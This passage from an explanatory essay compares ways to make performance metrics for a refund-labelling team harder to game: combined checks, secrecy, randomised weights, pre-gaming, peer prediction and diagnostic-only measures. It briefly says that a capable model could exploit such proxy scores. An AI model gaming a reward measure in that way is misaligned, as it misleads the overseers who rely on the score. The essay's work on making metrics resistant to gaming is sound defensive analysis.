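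The rule can discard many good labels. Suppose the company applies four checks to its 2,500 positive labels, of which 750 are wrong. If each check independently rejects 10% of the correct labels, only 1,148 of the 1,750 correct labels (66%) pass all four. If each check also independently lets through 30% of the wrong labels, about 6 wrong labels pass all four, and precision is 99.5%. If all four checks let through the same wrong labels, 225 pass and precision is 84%.

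Nechepurenko proves that seven matching records are no evidence of what happened if somebody copied them all from one file. The paper's test covered 12 financial scenarios and 84 retained records, but it did not test whether those records came from independent sources. Before a labelling team counts its checks as separate evidence, it should measure how often they fail on the same audited labels.

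### Secrecy, randomisation and late decisions

A company can also make a score harder to game by limiting what people know about it in advance. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) discusses several ways to do this, each with a drawback.

People can't tailor their work to a secret measure, but they gradually infer it from who gets rewarded, and may see it as unfair. The refund company should keep its audit emails secret but publish its threshold t, because a labeller needs t to decide when to withhold a label.

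The company could set the weights on precision, recall and customer complaints at random. This would make gaming any one of them less rewarding, but the weights might not reflect what the company cares about. Auditing a random sample avoids this problem because it leaves the goal unchanged.

Scoring a system on several measures makes it harder for the system to neglect what any one of them leaves out. But each new measure needs its own defences against gaming, and extra measures don't help if the same trick raises them all. Near-copies, for example, raise both precision and recall.

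The company could use later specification, which means settling some details after the work is finished, such as which month's emails to audit. This keeps the measure simple, but it gives whoever decides a chance to favour a friend or make the results look better. Manheim suggests agreeing on a random draw beforehand and carrying it out at the end, which removes most of that discretion.

Manheim also recommends "pre-gaming", or trying to exploit a measure before adopting it. An engineer could spend a day trying to raise the score without improving any labels. Rewarding people for reaching a target instead of for every extra point can also reduce the pressure to game the score, although they may stop improving once they reach it.

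### The objection that every replacement is another proxy

These scores are also proxies, so a determined team or a capable model could find ways to exploit them. The result by Skalse and colleagues supports this, and Manheim agrees that good design won't make a measure impossible to exploit. But some proxies are much harder to exploit than others.

| Rule | What remains open to gaming | Main cost |
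|---|---|---|
| Break-even penalty | Near-copies, loose definitions, the choice of t | Noisy scores from small audits |
| Brier score | Choosing easy items | Reference labels for every kind of item |
| Separate forecasts for each action | Steering the company towards predictable actions | Sometimes acting at random |
| Audit penalty | Errors that clerks tend to miss | Honest firms can lose money by chance |
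| Decoupled approval | Interference that favours particular answers | Supervisors must judge actions in advance |
| Peer prediction | Shared signals and shared mistakes | Several independent labellers |
| All conditions required | Errors that every check misses | Many correct labels lost |
| Secrecy and late decisions | Leaks and favouritism | Less trust and slower feedback |

If the team is scored on precision alone, an engineer can raise its figure from 95% to 99% by changing one number, without breaking any rule. The same change lowers the team's score by 320 points under the break-even penalty. To raise that score dishonestly, the team would have to get copies past the merging rule, change the definition in a dated entry, or influence a clerk, all of which take more work and are more likely to leave evidence.

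A replacement score can also be easier to exploit than the original. If a company uses peer prediction among five copies of one model, the copies' shared mistakes raise the score even without any attempt to cheat. When clerks can supply reference labels, the break-even penalty on audited labels is the better choice, and disagreement between models is more useful for choosing which emails to audit than for scoring labels.

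Sometimes the company shouldn't attach a reward to the figure at all. Manheim suggests using some measures only to diagnose problems, such as finding people who need help, and not to decide bonuses. The refund company could likewise watch promoted precision for sudden changes and leave it out of both bonuses and training. The team would then have less reason to distort the figure, but the company would need another way to choose between versions of the labeller.
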